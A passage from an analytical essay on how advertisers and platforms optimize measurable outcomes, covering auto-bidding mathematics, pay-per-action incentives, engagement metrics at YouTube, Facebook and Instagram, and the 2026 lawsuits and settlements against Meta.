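A soft-drink maker hopes that people who see its ad today will buy a bottle in a shop next month, but nobody can match that purchase to a particular showing of the ad. Yang and colleagues call such companies brand advertisers, because they pursue awareness and long-term growth, and they call companies that seek immediate sales or sign-ups performance advertisers. Brand advertisers are the natural comparison for testing the adoption claim, because they buy from the same websites and often through the same auctions, but their results are hard to measure. They have kept buying impressions and reach (the number of different people who see an ad).

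This fits well with at least the weaker claim that companies optimize the recordable quantity closest to what they want. However, the 35% of revenue priced by impressions in 2019 does not measure brand advertisers' share, because many performance campaigns also pay by the impression.

Brand advertisers are also worse off when they compete with buyers who can measure what each impression is worth. Arnosti, Beck and Milgrom (2016), in *Adverse Selection and Auction Design for Internet Display Advertising*, modelled auctions in which performance advertisers know the value of each impression and brand advertisers don't. Suppose half of a site's visitors are in the mood to shop, and a thousand impressions are worth $6 to a brand advertiser if shown to them and $2 if shown to the rest. The brand advertiser can't tell the two groups apart, so it bids the average, $4, for everyone. A performance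 advertiser that can identify the shoppers bids $10 for them and $3 for the others. The brand advertiser then wins only the others, and in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, it pays $3 for impressions worth $2. Its position gets worse as its rival's predictions improve. The spread of measurement therefore puts pressure on advertisers who would otherwise have been content to buy impressions.

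Streaming television services must also increasingly prove that their ads bring additional viewers or sales, according to the 2026 IAB report, as advertisers come to expect the measurement they get from search and social media. IAB's chief executive, David Cohen, said the American market, which took in $294.6 billion in 2025, "has reoriented around performance channels" (Advanced Television, *Creator advertising now a core media channel*, 2026).

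The same IAB report contains evidence that measurement can get worse. Privacy rules and the big platforms' refusal to share data make it harder to connect an ad with a later purchase, and bots account for more than half of web traffic. Advertisers have responded by building new ways to send sales data to the platforms and by turning to statistical models, and they don't seem to be returning to reach as a goal. Their persistence supports the adoption claim more strongly than the original switch to clicks does, because that switch required little of them.

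### The bidding problem

Auto-bidding is software that turns an advertiser's goal and limits into a bid for each auction. Either the platform that runs the auction or another company can supply it. Number the auctions 1, 2, 3 and so on. In auction j, let v_j be the predicted probability that showing the ad leads to a conversion and p_j the price of winning. Let x_j be 1 if the software wins and 0 if it loses. With a budget B and a target CPA of T dollars, the problem is to

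maximize Σ x_j v_j

subject to Σ x_j p_j ≤ B and Σ x_j p_j ≤ T · Σ x_j v_j.

The first limit caps total spending. The second allows T dollars of spending for each expected conversion, which keeps the average cost at or below T. (In the Google survey, τ corresponds to 1/T in the statement of the problem and to T in its solution.)

Aggarwal and colleagues solve this by attaching a multiplier to each limit, α_B for the budget and α_T for the target. A multiplier measures how many more conversions the advertiser would get if the limit were one dollar looser. Winning auction j gains v_j conversions. It also uses p_j dollars of the budget, and it changes the room under the target by T·v_j − p_j. Its net benefit is therefore

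v_j + α_T (T·v_j − p_j) − α_B p_j.

This is positive whenever p_j is below

b_j = v_j · (1 + α_T T) / (α_T + α_B),

so the software should bid exactly b_j. In an auction where the winner's bid doesn't affect the price it pays, such as a second-price auction for a single slot, that bid wins every impression worth buying and no others. The fraction is the same in all auctions. Once the predictions are in place, the whole strategy comes down to choosing one number and multiplying it by the probability of a conversion.

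If the budget is ample and only the target matters, α_B is zero and the formula becomes

b_j = (T + 1/α_T) · v_j.

The software thus bids more than T per expected conversion. This surprises people who think of the target as the most they will pay for a conversion, but it follows from setting a limit on the average. Take a target of $20 and three auctions, each with a 1% chance of a conversion:

| Auction | Price | Cost per expected conversion | Average cost if the software buys this and all cheaper ones |
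|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.10 | $10 | $10.00 |
| 2 | $0.25 | $25 | $17.50 |
| 3 | $0.40 | $40 | $25.00 |

Bidding $20 per expected conversion means offering $0.20 each time, which wins only the first auction. Offering $0.30 wins the first two, at an average of $0.35 / 0.02 = $17.50 per conversion. This is within the target even though the second purchase costs $25 per conversion, because the first costs much less. Buying the third as well would raise the average to $25, so the software stops at two.

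Whether the second purchase benefits the advertiser depends on what a conversion is worth to it. If each conversion is worth $22, winning only the first auction brings an expected profit of $0.22 − $0.10 = $0.12, and winning both brings $0.44 − $0.35 = $0.09. The second purchase doubles the expected conversions but reduces the expected profit by a quarter. It also raises the platform's revenue from $0.10 to $0.35. Aggarwal and colleagues give a version of the problem that maximizes value minus spending, and a bidder using it would skip the second auction. But this version requires the advertiser to put a dollar value on each conversion, which they note can be difficult, and many advertisers choose to maximize the number of conversions.

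Advertisers can also gain by misstating their targets. Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Incentive Mechanism Design for ROI-constrained Auto-bidding*, a paper with several Baidu authors, give an example in which the platform awards each slot to the advertiser with the highest target and charges the second-highest target. An advertiser with a true target of $4 faces a rival at $5 in one auction and a rival at $1 in another. It wins only the second auction if it states its true target, but by stating a target above $5 it wins both for $6, an average of $3, which is still below its true target. Li and colleagues proved that, in a market with many auctions, advertisers have no reason to misstate a target only if their average cost equals the target they stated. If the average cost were lower, an advertiser who cared only about volume could overstate its target and get more conversions. A target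 CPA that advertisers can safely state truthfully is therefore the average price they should expect to pay.

### Bidding without knowing the future

The formula assumes the right multipliers, which depend on auctions that haven't happened yet. Platforms estimate them from past data and then correct them as the campaign runs. The Google survey describes a simple method for an advertiser who maximizes profit with only a budget to respect. Here v_j is the expected value of winning in dollars, the bid is v_j / (1 + α), and after each of m auctions the software updates α by the rule

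new α = max(α + η · (p_j − B/m), 0),

where p_j is what the advertiser has just paid, B/m is the planned spending per auction and η is a small step size. When spending runs ahead of plan, α rises and the next bid falls. (The survey prints the difference the other way round, as B/m − p_j. That would raise bids after overspending, and it contradicts the survey's own description of the rule as self-correcting.)

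An advertiser with $100 to spend over 1,000 auctions plans to spend $0.10 per auction. If η is 0.03 and the advertiser wins an impression for $0.25, α goes up by 0.0045. If it loses and pays nothing, α goes down by 0.003. When values and prices come from a stable random process, the total expected loss compared with perfect foresight grows only with the square root of the number of auctions, so four times as many auctions means half the loss per auction. Real markets drift, though, and in many auctions the price does depend on the winner's bid. In 2019, Google's ad exchange switched to first-price auctions, in which the winner pays what it bid and the best bid is no longer a fixed multiple of value.

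Newer systems learn the adjustments from logs. *PRO-Bid* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes one built with the Chinese company Alibaba. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to choose the bid multiplier at each step of a campaign. The network tracks the remaining budget and the number of conversions still needed. A campaign with $2,000 and a target of $20 per conversion needs 100 conversions. If it has spent $1,000 and obtained only 40, it needs 60 from the remaining $1,000, or one for every $16.67, and should bid more cautiously. Alibaba trains the network on recorded campaigns because testing unproven bids in live auctions could lose a lot of money.

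During training, Wu and colleagues apply the advertiser's CPA limit as a penalty, so the software learns to trade overruns against value rather than treat the limit as absolute. If a campaign's predicted cost exceeds the target, they multiply its predicted value by (target/cost) raised to a power of at least 1. With a power of 2, a 10% overrun reduces the score by 17%, so a plan that overruns by 10% can still win if it brings in more than 21% extra value.

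As in YouTube's 2016 ranker, the prediction model has an output-directed objective, and a separate rule sets the aim, which here is to get more conversions. Unlike that ranker, a bidder like Alibaba's also plans how to spread money across auctions over a whole campaign. It isn't rewarded for changing what people want, because the bidding problem treats conversion probabilities as fixed inputs.

### What the software pursues and what the advertiser pays for

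Advertisers can bid for conversions but pay when someone sees or clicks the ad. *Optimized Cost Per Click in Online Advertising* (2024) reports that such arrangements have become the most widely adopted in the industry, at Google, Meta, TikTok and Taobao among others. Meta, for example, bills app-install campaigns by the impression, while Baidu's system, as Li and colleagues describe it, pursues conversions and charges for clicks. Payment only for completed actions, which people in the industry once called the "Holy Grail" of online advertising, has become less common.

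The IAB figures count a Meta campaign that optimizes for installs as impression pricing, the same category as a 1996 banner. The plateau in performance pricing after 2014 is therefore poor evidence that advertisers' interest in outcomes had levelled off.

What the advertiser is billed for also determines who loses money when a prediction is wrong. Suppose a platform predicts a 1% conversion rate and charges $0.20 per impression, so that a conversion should cost $20. If the true rate is 0.5%, the advertiser pays $40 per conversion until the software corrects itself, and the platform still collects $0.20 per impression. If the advertiser instead paid $20 per conversion, the platform would collect only $0.10 per impression. It would seem fairer for the platform to carry this risk, since it makes the prediction, but advertisers control much of what happens after the click, and payment per conversion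 gives them several ways to exploit that control.

An advertiser that pays per reported sale could save money by not reporting some of its sales. An advertiser that pays per impression gains nothing directly from hiding sales, and the software will bid less for its ads if they appear not to work.

Payment per action also attracts advertisers whose sites convert poorly. *CPC/CPA Hybrid Bidding in a Second Price Auction* (Edelman and Lee, 2008) models advertisers choosing between paying per click and paying per purchase when the seller can't see each site's conversion rate. Advertisers with the most productive sites preferred to pay per click, while those with weaker sites preferred to pay per purchase. Suppose a click costs $1 and a purchase costs $20. A site that turns 10% of clicks into purchases would pay the equivalent of $2 a click if it paid per purchase, so it chooses to pay per click.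 A site that converts 2% would pay the equivalent of only $0.40 a click, so it chooses to pay per purchase. The platform ends up giving space to ads that seldom earn it anything.

*Skewed Bidding in Pay Per Action Auctions for Online Advertising*, by Agarwal, Athey and Yang, examines another weakness. Charging per click lets a platform bundle very different impressions into fairly uniform units, but actions vary from one advertiser to the next, and the platform has to estimate how often each will occur. An advertiser with better estimates can skew its bids towards the actions that the platform overestimates. For example, suppose a platform ranks ads by expected payment and expects 2% of viewers to sign up and 1% to buy, but the advertiser knows that only 1% will sign up. If the advertiser offers $5 per sign-up and $10 per purchase, the platform expects $0.20 per impression and receives $0.15.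 If it offers $10 per sign-up and nothing for purchases, the platform still expects $0.20, so the ad keeps its rank, but the advertiser pays only $0.10, two-thirds as much.

*Double Marginalization in Performance-Based Advertising* analyses how payment per action also affects shoppers, by distorting the prices of the advertised goods. A fee on each sale acts like an extra production cost, and the seller passes some of it on. If a product costs nothing to make and sells 100 − P units at a price of P dollars, the seller does best at $50, with 50 sales. If the seller owes the platform $20 per sale, its best price rises to $60 and sales fall to 40. The seller and the platform together then take in $2,400 instead of $2,500. A charge per impression doesn't affect the best price once the ad has run, because the seller owes the same amount whether or not the viewer buys.

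These problems are reasons not to charge advertisers per conversion, but a platform can still optimize for conversions despite them. For the adoption claim, this means that buyers and sellers can commit to an outcome as a machine's objective even when they can't write a workable contract for it.

### Campaigns with only a goal and a budget

In spring 2025, Mark Zuckerberg described where Meta wanted to take ad buying. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, he imagined a business that names the outcome it wants, connects its bank account and tells Meta, "I will pay you for as many business outcomes as you can achieve". The business would not need to make an ad, choose an audience or measure results beyond reading what Meta reports. In Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg*, he called the idea "the ultimate business results machine". His words literally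 describe payment per outcome, with all its difficulties, but advertisers could get much the same service while paying per impression.

Zuckerberg said measurement was probably the first piece Meta built, so that it could organize the business around delivering results instead of showing impressions. Automated targeting followed. Businesses used to ask for, say, women aged 18 to 24 in a particular place. Over the previous five to ten years, Meta had come to discourage such limits because it believed it could find likely customers better than the business could, though businesses that insist can still set them. The ad itself was the main piece left for the business to supply, and he thought Meta was "pretty close" to producing that too.

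Baidu had built much of this by 2019. Its system set the bids, matched ads to searches without relying on the advertiser's keywords, and combined headlines, images and layouts from material the advertiser supplied. More recently, software has begun to write the material itself, which brings language models into the same loop.

Progress since Zuckerberg's interview has been uneven. The April 2026 IAB report found that platforms, agencies and software firms were in the early days of developing tools that plan campaigns and sometimes run them autonomously. Most of the progress was in helping agencies run and improve campaigns, with much less in fully autonomous buying. At that year's Cannes Lions advertising festival, Derya Matras of Meta discussed the automation of media and creative work and why AI would not replace agencies (The Media Leader, *‘It’s not like we knowingly have bad ads’*, 2026).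 As Aggarwal and colleagues described them in 2024, Google's products set the bid in each auction, but advertisers still choose the goal and its limits.

Bidding is largely automatic for advertisers who want it, Meta prefers to choose the audience itself, and people still do much of the work of making ads and planning campaigns. Measurement is the task an advertiser has the most reason to keep, because otherwise the company that spends its budget also counts the results.

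## What company records and testimony show about the choice of engagement metrics

Engineering papers describe how a system optimizes a metric, but they seldom explain why managers chose it or what happened when staff objected. Blog posts, leaked documents and trial exhibits provide some of this information for YouTube, Facebook and Instagram.

A company can "maximize" a number in several senses, so these records need to be read with care. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a one-day workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms. It separates four levels of objective. The first is goals for a whole company or team, such as the number of daily users. The second is team goals measured over six to twelve months, by comparing users who received new features with a holdout group that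 didn't. The third is the results used to decide whether to launch a feature, usually from a test of one or two weeks. The fourth is the weights in the ranking formula. Because a company can abandon a metric at one level and keep it at another, an executive who says the company no longer has a certain goal and a critic who finds the same metric in the code may both be right.

### YouTube: views, watch time and satisfaction

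Until 2012, YouTube designed its search results and suggested videos to get views, which rewarded uploaders who attracted clicks with misleading images. In a blog post that year, YouTube said it would favour videos that increased the time people spent watching, including time spent on whatever they watched next.

Views fell by about 20%, but YouTube kept the change. Watch time rose immediately and continued to rise. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later company account in which clicks fell in the short term but more people kept using the site in the long term.

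YouTube's post gave several reasons for the switch. The company took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found. Longer viewing also gave video creators more engaged audiences and more chances to earn money. And YouTube wanted to grow. Its users watched over 4 billion hours a month, but the average household watched several hours of television a day. Only the first reason depends on watch time being a good proxy for satisfaction, so the company would have had a commercial motive to raise watch time even if the proxy had failed.

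YouTube then set a goal of a billion hours of watch time a day. That meant growing more than sevenfold from four billion hours a month, or about 130 million a day. The site reached the goal in 2016. Goodrow, then YouTube's vice-president of engineering, announced the milestone in *You know what's cool?* and called watch time a better guide than views to whether someone really enjoyed a video. Cheaper phones and faster connections must have helped, and Goodrow didn't estimate how much of the growth came from recommendations.

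Bergen and Shaw (2019) reported in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* that critics inside and outside YouTube said watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. A spokeswoman told them that YouTube had changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged from viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. YouTube later introduced two more internal metrics. One counted all the time people spent on the site, including reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was supposed to identify videos that did something more constructive than hold people's attention, but in April 2019 YouTube still hadn't decided how to calculate it. The company wouldn't say whether it had stopped using plain watch time.

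Asking viewers whether they are satisfied is a weak test because it only captures the opinions of people who chose to watch. Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 likes for every dislike on its five latest videos. Its audience was satisfied, but the objection to the channel was its effect on everyone else. Organized groups can also push ratings down, as YouTube found when crowds of viewers disliked its own end-of-year video to protest company policy.

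Survey answers are scarce too, so platforms train models to predict what each user would have answered. One platform at the 2024 workshop reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, which means they accounted for roughly 4% of the variation. Predictions this weak can still improve an average over billions of recommendations, but they are a poor guide to what a particular viewer thinks of a particular video.

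In January 2019, YouTube also said it was hiring people to review videos under guidelines that Google's search business had used for years, and that it would train its software on their verdicts. This is a partial exception to the adoption claim, because reviewers judge the video itself. YouTube was adding an output-directed component to a system that had been optimized for viewing for years, but it kept the outcome metrics.

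### Facebook: meaningful social interactions

Facebook changed its feed in 2018 to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Zuckerberg presented this as a change for users' well-being, with more posts from friends and family and less passive viewing. According to leaked documents that the Wall Street Journal described in 2021, staff also feared that people, who had been commenting and sharing less during 2017, might eventually stop using Facebook.

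The Journal also published the point values used in the new score. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a substantial comment or reshare was worth 30. Multipliers then adjusted these points according to how close the two people were. Under these weights, a 1% chance of a substantial comment added more to a post's score (0.30) than a 25% chance of a like (0.25). The formula gave a substantial comment the same points whether it was friendly or hostile.

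Facebook tested whether the change did what Zuckerberg said it was meant to do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal 2018 survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group kept off it for six months. In another comparison that year, the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction was 0.5% higher with the new ranking. Measures of whether the feed was relevant and showed people who mattered to the user hardly changed.

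A holdout test of this kind can miss the largest effects of a ranking change. If newspapers and politicians start writing angrier posts because the new formula rewards them, people in the holdout group see those posts too, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal the effect. Facebook's researchers warned about this, and the Journal reported that they had found publishers and political parties reorienting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism.

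Cunningham and colleagues collected several other internal findings from this period. In 2019, a Facebook analysis found that items with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scoring system. A 2020 analysis used a survey that asked people whether a post was "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% or 2%, got more "bad" ratings and fewer "good" ones than average. The 2019 work also found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular Facebook pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They mainly copied posts that had already drawn high engagement.

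This evidence shows that Facebook knew its ranking signal often conflicted with its own standard of quality. It doesn't prove that the 2018 formula caused the problem, because emotional and copied posts did well before it. In 2021, Facebook stopped giving any weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts, but it didn't do the same for everything else.

In 2020, Facebook trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" in the survey, and moved those posts down the feed. The New York Times reported that November that the first version reduced objectionable posts but also reduced sessions, the number of times people opened Facebook. Staff then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but sessions didn't fall, and the company approved this version. Facebook acted on the survey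 only as far as it could without losing visits. In the terms of the 2024 workshop paper, "bad for the world" had a weight in the ranking formula, but Facebook used sessions to decide what to launch.

### Instagram: minutes per day

Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles in February 2026, in a lawsuit brought by a young woman who said social media had harmed her mental health. Her lawyers asked about a 2015 email that included a goal of raising time spent by 12%, and about later "milestones" for Instagram, which rose from 40 to 46 minutes of use a day. Zuckerberg replied that time spent is a proxy for value and that Meta had dropped such goals.

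An increase from 40 minutes to 46 is 15%, so the milestones were at least as ambitious as the old goal in percentage terms. A milestone might be only a forecast that managers compare with results, but it becomes a goal if teams are rewarded for reaching it. Zuckerberg's answer also does not settle what happened in launch tests and in the ranking formula. The best evidence on those comes from a different case, brought by the state of New Mexico. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes an internal presentation from June 2023: "Teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms." Narayanan, whom the court admitted as an expert on social media algorithms, testified that Meta commonly relied on very short experiments and could have measured value over longer periods.

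The claim that time is a proxy for value is reasonable for most products, since people tend to stop using things they don't like. But Zuckerberg had written in 2018 that posts that come close to breaking the rules get more engagement, even when people say afterwards that they don't like them. Meta's research on teenagers suggests another exception. An August 2022 presentation put 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users in a group with behaviours "associated with problematic use", and reported that 7.4% used the app late at night, at times likely to displace sleep.

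Average time spent can obscure very heavy use by a few people. Suppose nine users spend 30 minutes a day on an app and a tenth spends 130, for an average of 40. The average rises to 46 if all ten users add six minutes, or if the tenth user alone goes from 130 minutes to 190. A company that tracks only the average would count both as the same success. The second pattern is plausible, since the heaviest 1% of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users spent at least 290 minutes a day there, according to Meta's data.

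Other exhibits from the New Mexico trial show that staff understood how particular features affected use. A slide from May 2020 had arrows leading from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent". Several witnesses described an internal report from as early as 2018 that called autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications "addictive-like". Lawyers chose these documents from a much larger record to win a case, and a researcher's slide does not record a manager's decision. These documents are strong evidence that people at Meta had identified the problem, but weaker evidence of why managers kept the features.

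In the court's findings, the clearest link between ranking and harm is in account recommendations. Meta ran internal tests in June 2019 and found that Instagram recommended more minors' accounts, and more photos of teenagers, to users who already followed minors. According to the same document, 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. The court's findings give no comparable figure for ordinary users, but a recommender that predicts whom users will follow from whom they already follow will serve a predatory interest as efficiently as any other. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at the company, gave the jury much the same explanation.

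A platform can block such recommendations with a rule, without changing its objective. Meta says it now restricts suspicious adults from contacting teenagers and makes it harder for them to find teenagers' accounts. This kind of harm therefore shows that an engagement objective needs constraints, and that Meta's were inadequate in 2019. It is less useful for understanding harms from ordinary use, where there is no forbidden recommendation to filter out.

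### What staff found when they ranked by other signals

The workshop participants had no doubt that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform. In a 2018 Facebook test, users with a mostly chronological feed spent 3% less time there after ten days, and their time was still falling when the test ended. Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Any company that compared the two feeds by time spent would have chosen the one ranked by engagement.

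Participants also believed that adding other signals could keep people longer still. One type is a quality score, which rates an item without regard to who is looking at it. Two tests show how much the verdict on quality can depend on when the company looks:

| Test | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube lowered "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered and rose above the holdout group's after three months |
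| Facebook removed some quality scores from the ranking for one group | Posts seen up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower than normal after two years |

In the Facebook test, the quality scores with the biggest effect had been lowering the ranking of clickbait and pages stuffed with ads. A company that decides launches on two weeks of data would have rejected YouTube's change and been tempted to drop Facebook's quality scores. Both decisions would have reduced the time users spent on its service in the long run. Some of the harm people blame on engagement metrics may therefore come from judging changes too soon, which a company could fix out of self-interest.

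Self-interest does not always favor quality, though. In both tests, quality won because it eventually brought in more activity. The "bad for the world" test of 2020 is more informative because the stronger demotion reduced visits and Facebook backed away from it. Visits might have recovered after a few months, as watch time did at YouTube, but no published result shows whether they would have.

Surveys about individual posts also changed what people saw. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In 2022, Facebook analysts described a model that predicted dislike from small signals such as clicking the X in the corner of a post. Using it in ranking cut "viral inflammatory content" by 8% to 10% and raised the share of posts that people called worth their time by 3.3%. Five of the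 seven platforms at the workshop were already using surveys like these.

Survey results depend heavily on the question. People answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?", and they say almost anything is worth their time. Companies can also pick a question because it produces the answers they want. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" because the responses matched its existing measures of misinformation, so users' answers supported demotions that staff already wanted. This makes the survey a less independent check on the company's judgment, though it doesn't make the answers false.

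Another approach is to use engagement data but consider who engaged. In 2020, Facebook found that comments that drew responses from politically mixed audiences tended to be much better than those that appealed to one side, with less bullying and more helpful language. Clicks and replies can evidently indicate quality if a company doesn't simply add them up.

Cunningham and colleagues say they think platforms underuse these signals, and most of their participants had worked on projects that used them. Much of their public evidence comes from leaked Facebook documents, which may not be typical of other companies. Several platforms reported that ranking by surveys did or might improve retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that it does.

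### Verdicts and settlements in 2026

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury decided that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law. The judge had told jurors to count people under 18 who would not have used Meta's platforms if they had been properly informed of the risks. They counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. The next day, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported, the Los Angeles jury in the case where Zuckerberg had testified found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded the young woman $6 million.

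The Los Angeles judge refused the companies' request to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta then appealed, according to the Associated Press' July report, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

The second phase of the New Mexico trial, held without a jury, ended on 6 August. The judge ruled that Meta had contributed to a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million. The total of $942 million is under 2% of Meta's 2025 profit, which Fortune (2026) put at about $60 billion. The judge also ordered changes to the platforms, but they apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline (Education Week, 2026). Meta said it would appeal.

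A much larger case, brought by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey as a test for other states, went to trial in federal court in Oakland on 18 August. The trial was supposed to last through October. Meta settled after less than ten days, according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). The deal covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta will pay them between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). A separate agreement with Texas could bring the total to about $18 billion, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) explains. Payments run over ten years. The federal judge approved the deal for the 29 states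 before the court on the day it was announced, Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported.

The main design terms apply to Instagram and Facebook users under 18:

| Feature | Default setting | Exceptions and changes |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across both apps | A parent can lift the limit |
| Night use | Blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. | A parent can lift the block |
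| Notifications | Muted from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days | Direct messages and security alerts still arrive |
| Counts of likes | Hidden | |
| Autoplay | On | The teenager can turn it off, or a parent can require this |
| Personalized feed | On | The teenager can choose a feed without personalization, or a parent can require it |

Teenagers will also see a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and again when the day's total reaches 60 and 90 minutes. Direct messaging doesn't count towards the time limit and stays available at night. Minnesota's announcement calls the time limit a "hard cap", but a parent can remove it (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026).

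These terms limit how long and at what hours the system can pursue engagement with a teenager, and they let users who ask opt out of personalized ranking, but they don't change what the default feed maximizes. Past experience suggests that few will opt out. In a 2021 internal document, Meta found that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, whereas 35% left them hidden when that was the default. On Twitter, between 1% and 10% of users opted out of the algorithmic feed. Meta has agreed to remind teenagers periodically about the non-personalized feed, which may somewhat increase how many choose it.

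About 30% of the money in Meta's deal is due only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments. Minnesota's account also includes Snapchat among the companies that would have to agree. If rivals join, the limit falls to one hour per app and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta (2026) argued that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. A firm that would otherwise give up engagement on its own has good reason to want its rivals bound by the same rule, whether or not it cares about teenagers' sleep.

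A second Los Angeles trial in the autumn did not produce another verdict on whether the apps had injured particular teenagers, because the companies settled. The plaintiffs, girls aged 16 and 18, said they had started on YouTube as early as age 3. They had settled with TikTok and YouTube before the trial. Meta settled with one just before the trial and with the other on 30 October, two days after jury selection began (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial*, 2026). Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled with both by 2 November (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). Thousands of similar lawsuits are still pending.

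Meta's largest penalty of the year was for deceiving Facebook users about their privacy and had little to do with engagement. In October, another New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion. The case arose after the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica harvested Facebook data (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*).

### What the courts decided about cause

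The Los Angeles verdict concerns one plaintiff and gives no estimate of how many other users were harmed, or how badly. Jurors in a California negligence case decide whether the defendant's carelessness was more likely than not a substantial factor in the harm. It need not be the only factor. Meta and YouTube blamed the plaintiff's difficult upbringing and denied that social media is clinically addictive, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. The jury could accept that the upbringing mattered and still find the companies liable.

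The New Mexico jury ruled on what Meta told the public, so it didn't have to find that anyone's mental health had suffered. The judge, however, found Meta's platforms to be "a significant contributing cause" of a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers. Part of the evidence was a 2023 survey, in which high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less, and 25% more likely to have attempted suicide. Some of that difference may arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time on their phones.

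The state's expert Zachary Ward tried to deal with this by adjusting for other differences recorded in the survey. Ward estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they wouldn't have had without social media. This adjustment works only for factors the survey asked about. If family conflict makes children both more depressed and more attached to their phones, and the survey measured it badly, the estimate would be too high.

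Even if Ward's figure is right, it compares social media with no social media, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking objective. It includes the effects of group chats, bullying by classmates and photographs of other people's parties, many of which would remain under a different ranking formula. Instagram switched from chronological order to predicted engagement in 2016, but major depression among American teenagers rose fairly steadily from 2009 to 2023, apart from a sharper increase during the pandemic, so the timing doesn't single out ranking either.

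The judge acknowledged other causes of the harm, including abuse, neglect, violence and poor neighbourhoods, and accepted that Meta shares responsibility with other companies. In a 2024 survey, 73% of American teenagers said they used YouTube every day and 57% said they used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. The judge also accepted that Meta's platforms are valuable to many people. Meta was held liable for contributing to the harm, which is much easier to show than being its main cause.

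Company experiments offer the sceptics some support. An Instagram study found that hiding likes, now a default under the settlement, reduced negative comparison with other people by 2% and had no effect on general well-being. Cunningham and colleagues report that most ranking changes affect broad outcomes too little to measure in a test of one to six months. But they warn against concluding that platforms have no such effects, since some groups may be much more vulnerable than the average user, and experiments on individuals miss changes in what publishers produce.

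The August settlement contains no finding about cause, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because it wants to avoid months of damaging testimony and a small chance of an enormous penalty. The minimum payment of $12.2 billion over ten years averages about 2% of Meta's 2025 profit each year, which a cautious board might accept even if it believed the company's defence. James Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, however, said Zuckerberg settled because of the evidence emerging at the trial and pending legislation in California.

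Other critics object to how the states obtained the new limits. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some observers think several of the concessions would have been unconstitutional if a law or a court had imposed them. A company can agree to restrictions on its own service that a legislature couldn't force on it. If these critics are right, the states may find it hard to get the same terms from a company that refuses to settle.

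Under the settlement, an independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years. Minnesota says the auditor and the states will also assess whether the new features work. Meta will give a new research foundation data from users who consent. Because the non-personalized feed is optional, researchers comparing teenagers who choose it with those who don't will have to separate the feed's effect from other differences between the groups.

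## What economic and mathematical models predict when a measurable outcome is maximized

A mathematical model can isolate the effect of a ranking objective, which the 2026 trials could not separate from everything else about social media. The modeler decides what the users are like and then changes only the objective, so the results hold only for users like the assumed ones. Economists studied the effects of rewarding a measurable outcome long before feeds existed, when they asked how an employer should pay people for work that it can only partly measure.

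### Rewarding the measurable part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discussed a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to teach what the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and thought a fixed salary would be better.

In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer pays a fixed amount plus α dollars for each unit of the work it can measure. Suppose there are two tasks and the employer can measure only the first. As long as the worker does some of both, the best reward is

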